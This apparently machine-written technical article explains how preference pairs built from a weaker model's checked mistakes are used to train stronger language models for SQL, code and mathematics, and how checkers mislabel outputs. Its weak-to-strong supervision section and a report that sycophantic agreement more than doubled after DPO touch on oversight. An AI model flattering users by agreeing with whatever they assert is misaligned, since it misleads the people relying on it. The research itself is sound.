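# Training a stronger model on a weaker model's checked mistakes

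## The method and the ideas behind it

Training on a weaker model's checked mistakes uses a smaller model's wrong answers to improve a larger language model. A separate program checks which answers are wrong. Training then makes the larger model more likely to give answers that passed the check and less likely to give answers that failed. Researchers use the method mainly where a computer can check the answers, as with database queries, program code and mathematics problems with known answers.

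One use of the method is text-to-SQL, the task of turning an ordinary question into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Suppose a shop wants to know how many customers ordered something in May. A small model writes a query that counts May's orders, and a database engine runs it and returns 340. The engine also runs a query already known to be correct, which counts each customer once, and returns 212. Because the results differ, the small model's query becomes the rejected half of a training pair for a larger model. The other half is a query for the same question whose result matched the correct one. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Text-to-SQL Data from Weak and Strong LLMs*, built such data from the queries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and used it to train models with 7 billion and 13 billion.

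The larger model here is the *student*, the model being trained, and the smaller one is the *weaker model*. The database engine is a *checker*, an automatic procedure outside the models that marks an output as pass or fail. It is also an *executor*, because it checks the output by running it. Another executor is a program that runs unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code returns the right value for a given input.

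### Sampling, imitation and preference

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process, called sampling, repeats with the longer text. The same prompt can therefore yield both correct and incorrect queries, which a checker can sort. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this product, the log-probability.

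Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good responses, making each token of those responses more probable. Yang and colleagues first used SFT to train their student models on queries from human annotators and from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. SFT can use only responses worth imitating, which excludes failed queries.

The failed query can be used in a preference pair, which is one prompt with two responses, one marked *chosen* and the other *rejected*. The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO freezes a copy of the student, called the reference model, and trains the student to widen the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, relative to the gap in the reference model. The gap can widen even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls more.

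Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use a fixed set of pairs. As *ReSyn* (2026) outlines it, the student receives a question and samples several answers, a checker scores each answer 1 or 0, and an update makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. The updated student then samples again. Such data are *on-policy*, meaning that they come from the model being trained. Outputs from any other source, including a weaker model, are *off-policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, identifies exploration as the main difficulty of RLVR, because the student must happen to produce correct answers before a checker can reward them. It also notes that the method applies only where something can verify the output objectively.

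Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give three reasons to keep using fixed pairs even though RLVR already trains a model on checked outputs: DPO takes less compute than on-policy training, it works where no checker exists, and it leaves a better starting point for RLVR than SFT alone. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of openly released models, reports figures for the third. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different sequences of these methods and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks. SFT alone gave 70.1, SFT then RLVR 71.9, SFT then DPO 72.7, and SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order 74.1. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so a one-point gap is weak evidence, but the full sequence scored four points higher than SFT alone. In the DPO pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model supplied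 every chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model every rejected one, and no checker labelled them.

### Why use a weaker model

The plainest reason to use a weaker model is that it needs less computation. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, estimated the computation needed to generate rejected responses for 24,248 coding prompts by multiplying a model's parameter count by the number of tokens it reads and writes. Smaller models needed between 0.9% and 50.1% of the computation that a model of the student's own size would need, with the lowest figure for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter student. The saving in measured time was smaller. Sampling eight candidates per prompt took the 0.5-billion model 1.22 GPU-hours and a 14-billion model 2.37, a ratio of about half, compared with the estimated 4%. The 0.5-billion model writes long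 answers, averaging 467 tokens against 240 to 305 for the other models in its family, and a 1.5-billion model finished sooner, in 0.53 hours.

A weaker model also makes mistakes often, which is useful because a prompt yields a pair only if the model fails on it. After SFT, Yang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model answered 40.7% of the development questions correctly on BIRD, a benchmark of large real-world databases, so roughly six in ten of its queries were available as mistakes.

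Yang and colleagues add that it is hard to get mistakes from strong models, because their makers have put so much effort into aligning them. Their own results fit this poorly. GPT-4 also got about half of the same BIRD questions wrong, answering 49.2% correctly. On Spider, an easier benchmark, it scored 72.9%, against 79.1% for the small model after SFT. Wrong queries from GPT-4 were not scarce in 2024, at least on these questions, so the argument from cost is stronger.

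The Olmo 3 developers had a different reason for using a weaker model. They found that training their student further to imitate the 32-billion-parameter model's responses made it worse. The same responses became useful training data again when paired with much poorer ones, and the developers made the rejected responses as poor as they could to increase the contrast. On this view, a weaker model is useful because its output is distinctly worse, whether or not a stronger model's mistakes could also be caught.

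In *PLUM*, a method for training code models, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) argue instead for using the student's own samples, which stay close to what the student actually produces. They argue that another model's outputs may teach the student to avoid things it would never have written. Cai and colleagues reply in effect that a student's own failures can be *near misses*, wrong responses that closely resemble correct ones. The reference model may already assign these high probability, which leaves DPO little to contrast. Both arguments are plausible, and deciding between them requires experiments that hold the rest of the pair fixed.

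### Supervising models stronger than the supervisor

The method also bears on a problem in AI safety. Developers now steer language models largely through human judgements of their outputs, but people may be unable to judge the work of models much more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this problem by analogy, with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones.

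Burns and colleagues hoped that the larger model had already learned enough about the task for imperfect labels to bring out that ability, though it could instead learn to reproduce its supervisor's errors. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is 0 if the larger model does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a supervisor at the level of the much earlier GPT-2. Recovery was particularly poor on predicting which chat responses people prefer.

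Progress since then has been fast on small test problems, but it is uncertain whether it extends beyond them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better ideas in Anthropic's production training, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

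An external checker changes this problem. In the shop example, the weaker model writes the query, but the verdict comes from a database and a query known to be correct. Such experiments can show what the student picks up from the *content* of the weaker model's outputs, even when the pass and fail marks are right. If the student improves, that doesn't prove that a weak judge can supervise a strong model, because the weaker model did not do the judging.

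*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two lines of work. A weaker agent, first trained on expert demonstrations, attempts tasks that take many steps, and the task environment scores each attempt. The researchers merge the attempts into a tree and pair those that begin with the same steps but then diverge, with one leading to a better outcome than the other. The stronger student trains on these pairs.

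### Four arrangements

Studies in this area differ in where the correct answer in each pair comes from, where the wrong one comes from, and how they decide which is which. A claim such as "weak data helps" can be based on any of these methods. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) differs most from the shop example because it uses no checker and prefers the answer from the larger of two small models.

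| Arrangement | Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides the order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model on both sides | The weaker model's pass | The weaker model's failure | An executor | Yang and colleagues |
| Weaker model on the rejected side only | A stronger teacher's checked answer | The weaker model's checked failure | A checker | Cai and colleagues |
| Two weaker models ranked by size | The larger one's response | The smaller one's response | Parameter count | Geng and colleagues |
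| Student on both sides | The student's own pass | The student's own failure | Unit tests | Zhang and colleagues |

The source of the chosen response limits what a student can gain. When the weaker model supplies both the chosen and the rejected response, a question it always gets wrong produces no pair, so the hardest questions drop out of the data. Using a stronger teacher for the chosen responses keeps those questions in. But the teacher's answers are also good training material, so an improvement may come entirely from them rather than from the weaker model's failures. Cai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the teacher for code and DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, both stronger than the models that supplied the mistakes.

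Ranking by size removes the guarantee that the chosen response is right. Both responses may be wrong, and on some prompts the smaller model will have done better. In exchange, the pairs take little computation or money to produce and cover tasks that no program can check. Geng and colleagues estimate that generating their data took about 6% of the computation needed for the established recipe they started from, which used models of around 70 billion parameters and spent roughly $10,000 on GPT-4o to rate the responses. They also see a link to oversight, since preferences between human-level outputs might one day help to train models beyond human level, but they leave that to future work.

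When the student writes both the chosen and the rejected responses, no weaker model is involved, so a gain is evidence only that checking and contrast help. This arrangement is the baseline that the others have to outperform. Some training recipes fall between the rows of the table. Olmo 3, for example, pairs a chosen response from a larger model with a rejected one from a smaller model. But that larger model is also far larger than the 7-billion-parameter student, so the results cannot show that two weaker models are enough.

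### Three questions for the evidence

Preference training uses both chosen (correct) and rejected (incorrect) responses, so if a student outperforms one that skipped this stage, the improvement could come from either or both. To test whether the rejected responses add anything, a control trains a second copy of the student on the chosen responses alone, for the same number of steps. The first copy's gain over the second is the most one can credit to the rejected responses.

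Curci and colleagues point out a shortcut in preference data from a single fixed pair of models: the student can learn the models' stylistic differences instead of what makes a response better. If the larger generator uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a preference for bullet points picks out the chosen response 75% of the time, regardless of quality. More consequential habits may spread in a similar way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the tendency to agree with whatever a user asserts more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after its DPO stage. Training only on the size-ranked pairs produced more of this agreement than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged. Passes and failures from the same model should offer less of this shortcut, because its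 style appears on both sides. The risk with these pairs is that a recurring mistake the checker misses ends up among the chosen responses.

The case for using weaker models is stronger if the student also improves on *out-of-domain* tasks, those of a different kind from the training data. A student trained on SQL may improve only at SQL, or it may get worse at other tasks. Yang and colleagues tested mainly on text-to-SQL and say that the value of their data method for code generation and mathematics remains to be examined. Narrow training can do harm in a related method. When the Olmo 3 developers ran reinforcement learning on a single test of instruction-following, higher scores on that test came with lower scores on a test of general chat.

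## Turning checked outputs into preference pairs

Building preference pairs from checked outputs, and training on them, takes eight steps:

1. Choose prompts that come with a reference answer or a set of tests.
2. Sample K outputs for each prompt. Most of the studies below use a K between 8 and 50.
3. Extract the query or program from each output and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. A time limit stops endless loops.
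4. Label each output as a pass or a fail.
5. Remove duplicates, because a model often gives the same answer several times.
6. Pair a pass with a fail for the same prompt.
7. Filter out uninformative pairs, such as two programs that differ only in their comments.
8. Train the student on the remaining pairs, usually with DPO.

The choice of prompts already tilts the data towards easy tasks, because hard tasks are often awkward to check. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) began with 28,246 programming problems from two public collections, TACO and APPS. They kept problems that require a named function and had a 32-billion-parameter model rewrite each reference solution as several smaller functions. After they discarded rewrites that failed the original tests, 5,018 problems remained. In TACO, 52% of the easy problems survived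 the rewriting but only 19% of the medium ones did. No problems labelled hard reached the rewriting step.

### Labelling and pairing

For SQL, the label depends on the result of a query and not on its wording. Let y be the reference query, y′ the weaker model's query, and E the operation of running a query on the database. The rule that Yang and colleagues give is:

- y_w = y′ if E(y′) = E(y)
- y_l = y′ if E(y′) ≠ E(y)

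The winner, y_w, can serve as the chosen response and the loser, y_l, as the rejected one. Unit tests make a reference program unnecessary, because a program is a winner if it passes every test and a loser if it fails any.

Suppose the shop's database holds these four orders, and the question is "Which customers ordered something in May?"

| order_id | customer | month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 5 |
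| 2 | Ben | 5 |
| 3 | Ana | 5 |
| 4 | Cleo | 6 |

The reference query, `SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders WHERE month = 5`, returns Ana and Ben. The weaker model writes three queries:

| Weaker model's query | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE month = 5 GROUP BY customer` | Ana, Ben | Pass |
| `SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders WHERE month >= 5` | Ana, Ben, Cleo | Fail |
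| `SELECT DISTINCT client FROM orders WHERE month = 5` | Error: no such column | Fail |

The `GROUP BY` query passes although its text differs from the reference. It can be paired with either failing query. The query with `>=` differs from the reference by one character and would have passed if Cleo had not ordered in June. The query with `client` refers to a column that does not exist.

The labelling rule treats programs that don't run the same as programs that run and give a wrong answer, but the recipes built on it do not. PLUM removes programs that contain syntax errors or don't run, so every rejected program runs and gives a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the same chosen programs but rejecting only programs that didn't run. This did worse than PLUM in most cases and sometimes left the student worse than before training. Programs that don't run are easy to collect,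 but this evidence suggests they make poor rejected responses by themselves.

Recipes also differ in how they pair passing outputs with failing ones. The simplest method is to draw one of each at random, as *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does for SQL queries sampled from the student. *ExCoT* (2025) instead samples from GPT-4o and pairs the passing and failing solutions that differ most, on the view that a large contrast gives a clearer signal.

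A preference pair can also consist of two correct answers. *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026) describes sampling 16 answers with written reasoning and 16 without. When all 32 are correct, an answer without reasoning becomes the chosen response and one with reasoning becomes the rejected response. This teaches the student to skip reasoning it does not need.

### Which prompts yield a pair

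A prompt yields a pair only if its samples include both a pass and a fail. Let p be the probability that a single sample passes. If the samples are independent, all K pass with probability p^K and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of getting at least one of each is therefore

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

| Pass probability p | K = 8 | K = 20 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
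| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

With eight samples per prompt, a prompt that the weaker model solves 40% of the time almost always yields a pair, while one it solves 1% of the time rarely does. Very easy prompts often yield no pair either, though the student probably has less to learn from them. Drawing more samples helps with moderately hard prompts, but the hardest ones need far more.

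A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many pairs it will produce. At K = 8, a model with a 40% chance of solving each prompt yields pairs from 98% of the prompts. A model that always solves 40% of the prompts and never solves the rest has the same accuracy but yields no pairs.

Real models fall between these extremes, and in some measurements they are far from the favourable one. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36.7% of the programs generated with GPT-4o passed their tests at the first attempt. Five attempts solved 51.9% of a sample of 5,000 tasks, whereas they would have solved about 90% if every task had a 36.7% chance of success at each attempt.

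Nechnech and colleagues drew eight samples per problem from a 3-billion-parameter student and kept at most one pass and one failure for each of the 5,018 problems, which left 6,422 programs. If every problem supplied at least one program, only 1,404 problems, or 28%, supplied both a pass and a failure. If every problem had the same pass probability, it would have to be about 0.04 or 0.96 to produce so few pairs. Their sampling temperature of 0.4 may be part of the reason, because it makes repeated samples more alike.

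### Keeping the hard prompts

The most direct remedy is to take the chosen response from a stronger teacher, as Cai and colleagues did. Each pair then needs only one failure from the weaker model, and K samples contain at least one with probability 1 − p^K, which is practically certain at p = 0.1 and K = 8. Prompts that the teacher cannot solve still drop out, so the teacher's ability, rather than the weaker model's, now limits how hard the prompts can be.

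Where a person has written a reference solution, using it avoids even that limit. Nechnech and colleagues had a Qwen model rewrite reference solutions, and they added the 5,018 rewritten solutions as passes when training two Qwen students. They left these solutions out when training a DeepSeek student because they had found that programs from another model's distribution made its results worse.

Repairing failed programs is another way to get passing ones. Wu and colleagues returned failed programs to the model with the tests' error messages, for up to five rounds. This produced a passing program for 67.5% of tasks, compared with 51.9% from five fresh samples. Drawing 15 further samples solved only 4% of the tasks still unsolved after five rounds of repair.

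*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a rule that doesn't require any program to pass every test. The student writes two programs, and the one that passes more tests becomes the chosen response. If they pass the same number, the one with fewer compilation or runtime errors wins. This can produce a pair from a problem that the student never solves, but training on that pair raises the probability of a wrong program. Wu and colleagues object to such rankings because the number of tests passed is a rough measure of quality. A program that fails most tests may need only a small edit, and one that passes most may contain a serious bug.

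The last remedy does without pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) takes single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let r be the change in a response's log-probability since training began, measured against the reference model. Let z be a baseline that estimates how far the student has drifted from the reference model overall. With equal weights for both kinds of response, the loss is

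- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a pass
- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a fail

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Training therefore pushes a pass above the baseline and a fail below it. Neither term refers to another response, so a prompt with eight failures and no pass can still contribute.

Using KTO does not guarantee that hard prompts stay in the training data, however. PLUM drops every prompt without a passing output even when it trains with KTO. Nechnech and colleagues keep unpaired programs. On the estimate above, 3,614 of their 6,422 programs had no partner, so DPO could not use them. The benefit of keeping them was small. The 3-billion-parameter student solved 11.5% of the hard subset of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks, with either method. On LiveCodeBench, which uses competition problems, it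 solved 11.2% with DPO and 11.6% with KTO. So many extra examples may have added so little because an unpaired failure on a hard problem gives the student a wrong solution to avoid but no correct one to learn from.

KTO can also be sensitive to the weight on failures. When Nechnech and colleagues multiplied the weight on failed programs by 2.5 in their variant of KTO, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 12.7% to 4.9%.

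### Recipes for code

Most published methods of this kind are for code, because unit tests take little compute to run. PLUM is one example. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple pass/fail method, and *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for models that must write their own tests. Other methods are Target-DPO, from Wu and colleagues, and STEP-KTODER, from Nechnech and colleagues.

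| Recipe | Who writes the code | Who writes the tests | What the student trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLUM | The student | GPT-4 | Random pairs with DPO, or all outputs with KTO |
| Miao and colleagues | The student | Programming websites | One random pair per problem |
| DSTC | The student | The student | Programs joined to tests |
| Target-DPO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | A repaired program and the faulty lines of an earlier version |
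| STEP-KTODER | The student | The source datasets and a 32-billion-parameter model | Whole programs and single functions |

None of these recipes relies on a weaker model in its main setup, so they don't test whether a weaker model's mistakes help. Four train the student on its own failures, and Target-DPO takes both sides of each pair from a model stronger than the student.

PLUM starts from instructions without tests. For each one, GPT-4 writes a reference solution and a set of tests, and Zhang and colleagues keep the tests only if the solution passes them. Between 42% and 64% of GPT-4's attempts passed this check, depending on the dataset. The student then writes 20 programs per instruction, or 50 for the most complex set of instructions, and the tests separate the programs that pass from those that fail. PLUM uses GPT-4's solutions only to screen the tests, not to train the student.

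Zhang and colleagues applied PLUM to six code models and averaged each model's scores on HumanEval (164 short Python problems), MBPP (a similar benchmark) and stricter versions of both. KTO raised the average for every model, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. Training on the passing programs alone raised the average for only two of the six models and lowered it for one by 6.7 points. On LiveCodeBench, KTO improved all five models tested, by 0.4 to 11.8 points.

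Miao and colleagues' procedure stays close to the basic eight steps. They collected problems and tests from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, sampled eight programs per problem, and randomly picked one that passed and one that failed, which gave about 3,000 pairs. DPO raised the scores of all three models they tested on all four benchmarks. The largest gain for any model on HumanEval was from 82.9% to 87.8%, or eight more problems solved.

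Both studies include the control trained on the chosen responses alone. In Miao and colleagues' study, this control lowered nine of the 12 scores, left two unchanged and raised one, although they describe it as a smaller improvement than DPO's. Training the student on its own passing programs seems to have made it worse, as it did for most of the models in PLUM. The gap between DPO and the control therefore overstates how much DPO improved the student. It is safer to compare DPO with the untrained student, and DPO still scores a few points higher.

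DSTC needs no outside source of tests because the student writes several programs and several tests for each instruction. The executor then runs every program against every test. Suppose program A passes tests 1, 2 and 3, program B passes 1 and 2, and program C passes only 1. The chosen response is A, which passes the most tests, followed by test 3, the hardest test that A passes. The rejected response combines the easiest test that at least one program fails with the worst program that fails it. Every program passes test 1, so the rejected response is C followed by test 2.

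Joining code and test protects against some bad tests. The executor has confirmed that A passes test 3 and C fails test 2, so A with test 3 is correctly ranked above C with test 2 as a code-and-test combination, even when a test misrepresents the task. A wrong program can still be joined with a wrong test that it happens to pass.

Liu and colleagues measured how often this problem arises, using tests from a much larger model. The chosen program was correct and the rejected one incorrect in 26.2% of pairs built without their selection and 36.9% of pairs built with it. The published accuracies of the chosen and rejected programs (51.9% and 16.7%) imply that about 2% of the selected pairs were in the wrong order. In the remaining 61%, both programs were right or both were wrong.

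Even so, DPO with DSTC raised a 15-billion-parameter student from 72.0% to 74.4% on HumanEval, while DPO on the unselected pairs lowered it to 70.1%. Selection made a larger difference for KTO, which reached 73.8% with DSTC and fell to 62.8% without it. DPO's 2.4-point gain amounts to only four problems on the benchmark, but the losses without selection suggest that self-written tests need this sort of screening.

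Target-DPO addresses a different weakness, which is that ordinary DPO lowers the probability of a whole failed program even when only one line is wrong. Wu and colleagues use a program repaired by GPT-4o as the chosen response and an earlier version of it as the rejected response. They mark the lines of the earlier version that do not appear in the repaired one. For the rejected program, Target-DPO adds up the change in log-probability over only the marked lines, whereas DPO adds it up over every token. Target-DPO still counts every token of the chosen program. When the researchers masked the chosen program in the same way, the student lost much of its ability to write complete programs.

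This recipe needs heavy filtering. Wu and colleagues began with 104,000 pairs and removed those that differed only in comments, differed by more than 20 lines, or had the same program structure, which left 84,000. They then kept the 59,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged to differ in logic.

The gains look large until one separates the two sides of the pair. Averaging the published scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HumanEval, MBPP and two versions of BigCodeBench gives these figures:

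| Training on Wu and colleagues' data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 48.7 |
| SFT on the faulty programs | 61.0 |
| SFT on the repaired programs | 63.0 |
| Target-DPO | 64.0 |
| Target-DPO with an added SFT term | 65.0 |

Restricting the penalty to the faulty lines clearly matters, since ordinary DPO on the same near-identical programs made the student worse. But most of the improvement comes from SFT on the repaired programs, and penalizing the faulty lines adds one or two points. Even training the student to imitate the faulty programs gained 7.7 points. The student had no earlier instruction tuning, so any competent code from GPT-4o probably helped it.

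STEP-KTODER addresses the same weakness by testing functions separately. The student receives a program with the bodies of its functions removed and fills them in. The executor then inserts each function into the reference program, where everything else is correct, and runs tests written for that function. A program with three correct functions and one faulty one receives three positive labels and one negative, as well as a label for the whole program. These labels do locate the faults. Replacing the functions marked as failures with reference versions repaired 74.9% of failed programs, compared with 32.9% when the functions to replace were picked at random.

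Function tests can also expose a fault in a program that passes as a whole. In one scheduling problem, a program passed the dataset's tests although one of its functions gave too low an answer for some inputs. When Nechnech and colleagues ignored cases where the function tests and whole-program tests disagreed, their method's advantage over KTO on the hard subset of BigCodeBench disappeared. That advantage was already small, at 12.8% against 11.5%, or two problems out of 148. It recurred in three training runs with different random seeds, so it is probably not an accident of one run, but all three used the same few problems.

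The same researchers tested whether a language model could replace the executor. GPT-5.4 mini read each function and its tests and predicted the outcome. Its predictions matched the executor's results for 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed, so it mislabeled nearly half of the correct functions as failures. Training on its labels cut the student's score on the hard subset of BigCodeBench by about a quarter. Running the tests was therefore worthwhile, although preparing them took 43 of the roughly 78 GPU-hours needed to build the data, more than any other step. Sampling the student's programs took 11.

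### Checkers for mathematics and proofs

Mathematics problems with known answers need only an answer verifier, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. For their 12,288 mathematics prompts, Cai and colleagues kept a smaller model's solution as a rejected response only if the verifier marked its final answer wrong. This takes less computation than running code, but the label reflects only the final answer. A solution with one slip near the end gets the same label as one that misunderstands the problem, and a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning passes.

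The proof assistant Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by its rules. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) describes using Lean's checks to train a model that writes tactics, the commands that advance a proof. In that study, DPO increased the number of valid tactics when the preference pairs were collected during training, but not when they were collected in advance.

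The student that wrote more valid tactics proved slightly fewer theorems. The researchers suspect that valid tactics in their pairs tended to be longer, so the student learned to write long tactics whether or not they helped. Lean's labels were correct, but they only recorded whether a tactic was valid, not whether it brought the proof closer to completion.

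## When the checker is wrong

Unlike Lean, most checkers sometimes give the wrong label. A *false pass* is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a *false fail* is a correct output that it rejects. In a preference pair, a false pass can become the chosen response, which may push the student towards a mistake, and a false fail can become the rejected response, which may push the student away from a correct answer.

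### Accidental matches in SQL

Two queries are equivalent only if they return the same result on every possible database, but a checker usually compares them on one. Take the shop's four orders again, with the question "Which customers ordered something in May?" Suppose the weaker model writes `SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders WHERE month <= 5`. This asks for orders from January to May. The table holds no orders from before May, so the query returns Ana and Ben, as the reference does, and passes. One April order from a new customer, Dan, exposes the mistake:

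| Database | Reference (`month = 5`) | Weaker model's query (`month <= 5`) |
|---|---|---|
| Original four orders | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| With an April order from Dan | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben, Dan |

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes a case from BIRD in which the reference query averaged a customer's order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item. Zhu and Choi also tested queries that had passed during a training run with VeriEQL, a tool that looks for small databases on which two queries return different results. It found such a database for 32.8% of them on average.

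Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, proposed *test-suite accuracy*, which counts a query as correct only if it matches the reference on a whole set of databases. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Change one detail of the reference query at a time, such as a number or a comparison sign, to make "neighbour" queries that are probably wrong. Each reference had 94 neighbours on average.
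2. Generate databases with random contents, and mix in the values that appear in the reference query and close variants of them.
3. Keep a database only if it separates the reference from a neighbour that no database kept so far has separated.
4. Run the model's query and the reference on every kept database, and accept the query only if all the results match.

Databases that expose such small changes should expose other mistakes too. Zhong and colleagues used the databases the procedure kept, an average of 42 per query, to recheck the queries of 21 systems on Spider. They found that comparing results only on Spider's original databases had wrongly accepted 6.5% of all queries, and 11.0% on the hardest questions. The share of *wrong* queries accepted is higher. For a system that gets half its queries wrong, 6.5% of all queries is 13% of the wrong ones.

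Random databases can also cause false fails. In a basketball database, "team A won" and "team A scored more points" mean the same thing to a person. But a random database may record a winner with fewer points, so a query that uses the scores fails.

### Wrong reference answers

Extra databases do not help when the reference is wrong. Suppose the annotator who wrote the reference for counting the shop's May customers forgot to count each customer only once. The weaker model's wrong query would then pass, and a correct one would fail.

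Such errors are common. SQL experts working with Zhu and Choi checked about 2,500 training examples from BIRD and corrected the reference query in 52.1% of them. Each correction had to change the query's result, which ruled out changes of style. In one example, the question asked about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but the reference query selected tweets with more than 10. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, audited a separate sample of 600 BIRD training examples and corrected 62%.

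Benchmarks have the same problem. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found errors in 52.8% of BIRD's Mini-Dev set and 62.8% of the 121 public examples from Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. The errors were in the question, the accompanying notes or the query. All three audits come from overlapping teams at the University of Illinois. An earlier audit by another group found errors in 32.3% of Mini-Dev, so the rate depends partly on how closely the auditors look.

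The rule for comparing results causes further errors. BIRD's standard rule ignores row order, so a ranking in the wrong order passes. If a question asks for any two of an author's papers, a correct query fails unless it picks the same two as the reference. A correct query can also fail when several rows tie and the reference returns only one of them.

### Unit tests that are too loose or too strict

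A test can catch only the mistakes its inputs trigger. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python plotting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The test covered only the case where both had missing values, and an incorrect patch passed.

Some published error rates give the share of wrong programs that pass, while others give the share of passing programs that are wrong, and the two are easy to confuse. For the first, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports an average of 8.27% with its original tests and 2.11% after its developers added generated ones. The second also depends on who wrote the programs. *UTBoost* (2025) puts it at 28.4% for SWE-bench Lite and 15.7% for SWE-bench Verified, two benchmarks of real software bugs. *Precise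 Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found only 4 wrong patches among 216 that passed tests from LiveCodeBench, which takes its problems from contests whose tests are designed to catch wrong solutions.

Adding tests tends to replace false passes with false failures. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found that 15.3% of a small model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Zhang then audited all 2,821 such programs from one set of training runs and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. In most of the other cases, the extended tests rejected correct code, used inputs the problem did not allow, or hit time or memory limits.

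Some tests reject correct programs for lacking details that the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed. Tests for 35.5% of them required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI audited only tasks that the model often failed.

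Tests written by language models can reject correct solutions far more often. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), such test suites rejected 56–96% of correct solutions, mostly because they expected the wrong output. Suites that had first passed a trial on known-correct programs rejected at most 5% of correct solutions, while the others rejected 58–92%. PLUM's similar trial offers less assurance because it uses GPT-4's solutions, which may themselves be wrong.

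### Equivalent answers in mathematics

Rule-based answer verifiers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" for "1/2". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these verifiers accept are right, and that they reject 7–14% of correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false rejections to ordinary words in the answer or the reference answer.

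*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find correct answers that a verifier wrongly rejects, without using human judges. The method rewrites the reference answer in another form with the same value and counts every rejection as an error. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of this kind in which four configurations of common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Changing a verifier's settings could therefore produce quite different labels for preference pairs.

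A language model used as the verifier can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

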